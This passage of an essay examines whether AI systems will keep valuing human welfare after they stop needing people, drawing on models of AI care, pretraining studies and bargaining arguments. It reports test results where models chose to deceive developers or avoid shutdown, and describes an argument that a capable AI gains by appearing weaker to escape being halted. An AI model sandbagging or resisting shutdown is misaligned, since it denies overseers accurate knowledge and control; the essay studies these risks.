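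A lot then depends on what "a little" means. Someone who loves coffee and mildly likes tea doesn't order tea one morning in a hundred. They order coffee every day. Mohseni's model treats care in this way, as a weight α between 0 and 1 that the AI puts on people's welfare against its own goal. Once the AI no longer needs people, keeping them as well off as before AI requires

α ≥ κx / (κx + 0.63),

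where κ is the AI's output per unit of resources, x is the share people need, and 0.63 is people's welfare before AI on the model's scale. If people need a fifth of the resources, α must be at least 0.76 when κ is 10 and 0.97 when κ is 100. These figures depend on the units, but for an AI with unlimited uses for resources, the required weight keeps rising toward 1. It stops rising if the share people need shrinks as fast as κ grows.

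Greenblatt imagines an AI more like a person who gives a small fixed fraction of any income to charity, whatever else the money could buy. Such an AI would give people a billionth of its resources even if it could use that share to gain a galaxy. In support, Greenblatt argues that even people who mostly judge actions by their total benefit would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

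Competition among AI systems might erode this care, because a system that gives people nothing has more left to grow with. In Mohseni's model, uncaring systems spread if the average penalty for not caring is smaller than the share that caring systems give up. Stopping that spread takes a heavy penalty if the share is a fifth, but almost any penalty is enough if it is a billionth. With a share that small, uncaring systems would spread extremely slowly even without a penalty.

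But a billionth might not be enough for people to live well. Slight care makes survival more likely but does much less for human flourishing. Greenblatt's survivors could be living in shelters after AI systems had boiled the oceans, whereas Mohseni asks whether people are at least as well off as they were before AI.

### Values learned from people

Human data could also protect people even when no one needs more of it. If training on people's writing and judgments leads a system to value their welfare, it might continue to do so long after annotation ends.

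Training text seems to affect how models choose. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They then had each model choose between a good and a bad option in situations where an AI could gain by, for example, deceiving its developers or avoiding a shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad option 45 percent of the time. Filtering out most text about AI lowered this to 31 percent. Adding documents about AI systems that behaved well, which made up about 1 percent of the training text, lowered it to 9 percent.

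Much of the difference remained after all the models had gone through the same further training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model then chose the bad option 34 percent of the time, while the model with the added documents chose it 9 percent of the time.

Other AI models had written those documents, so even this benefit did not require new human writing. A small model's choice between two written options is also only weak evidence of how a powerful system would act if it had something to gain.

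Opinions can also pass from one model to another. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey questions that divided two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. On the questions the training covered, the models favored the more common view more strongly than the training data did. When the researchers used these models as teachers, the student models picked up the same leanings from tasks that contained no opinion questions. An AI company could therefore pass on people's values without asking people again, but it might also favor a majority's values over a minority's.

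Later training can remove what earlier training put in. Liu and colleagues started with models that ranged from almost always siding with Republicans to almost always siding with Democrats. Further training on example answers split evenly between the parties brought all of them close to neutral. Training on comparisons left much more of the original leaning. *Value Drifts* (2025) shows that later training can also move a model from a neutral answer to a supportive one on a question such as whether to stop immigration.

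Values acquired in this way could outlast an AI's dependence on people, because they don't require people to stay useful. A model can learn about kindness from an archive as well as from a living writer. But the archive also contains a great deal of cruelty, and whoever trains the next model decides what to keep. The trainer may be another AI, or a company under pressure to improve performance.

### Using the time

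A more modest claim is that people can use temporary dependence to secure rights and ownership. Mohseni rejects the hope of lasting mutual dependence but accepts this claim, writing that leverage "gives humans time".

A party that is growing stronger can't easily bind itself to today's terms. Suppose people and an AI each receive 40 units now. If development continues, there will be 200 units next year, but by then the AI will be strong enough to leave people only 20. People who foresee this will stop development while they can, leaving both sides at 40. Both would do better if the AI could bind itself now to give people 60 next year and keep 140. If the two sides wait until next year to negotiate, people will have nothing left to bargain with.

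People may not know how long they have. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI gains by appearing weaker, even if it wishes people well. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of the labor, chips and power behind AI still requires people, in addition to testing what AI can do.

Individual workers can't save enough in a short period to gain much security. Someone who earns $40,000 a year and saves a tenth of it for ten years, at a return of 5 percent, ends up with about $50,000. That yields $2,500 a year, far less than the lost wage. Laws can cover many more people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI before they lose their incentive to serve citizens, which it says has happened in oil-rich states. A public fund that bought shares in AI companies would also work best if it started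 early, while voters' work still mattered to the state.

Votes and shares are better to hold than data because a machine can't make them worthless by copying or predicting them. But both depend on enforcement. Mohseni argues that once people have no leverage, their rights are only as secure as the enforcer's concern for them, whether the enforcer is an AI or the people who control one.

The people with the most leverage today, such as specialist doctors, are not the ones who will most need protection. If everyone bargains separately, the period when AI needs human data will mostly benefit people who were already doing well. Broader rights have to come through governments, which still depend on their citizens' work and taxes far more than AI companies depend on annotators. How much time people have to secure those rights therefore depends mainly on how quickly AI replaces ordinary work, and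 only slightly on how long it needs their data.
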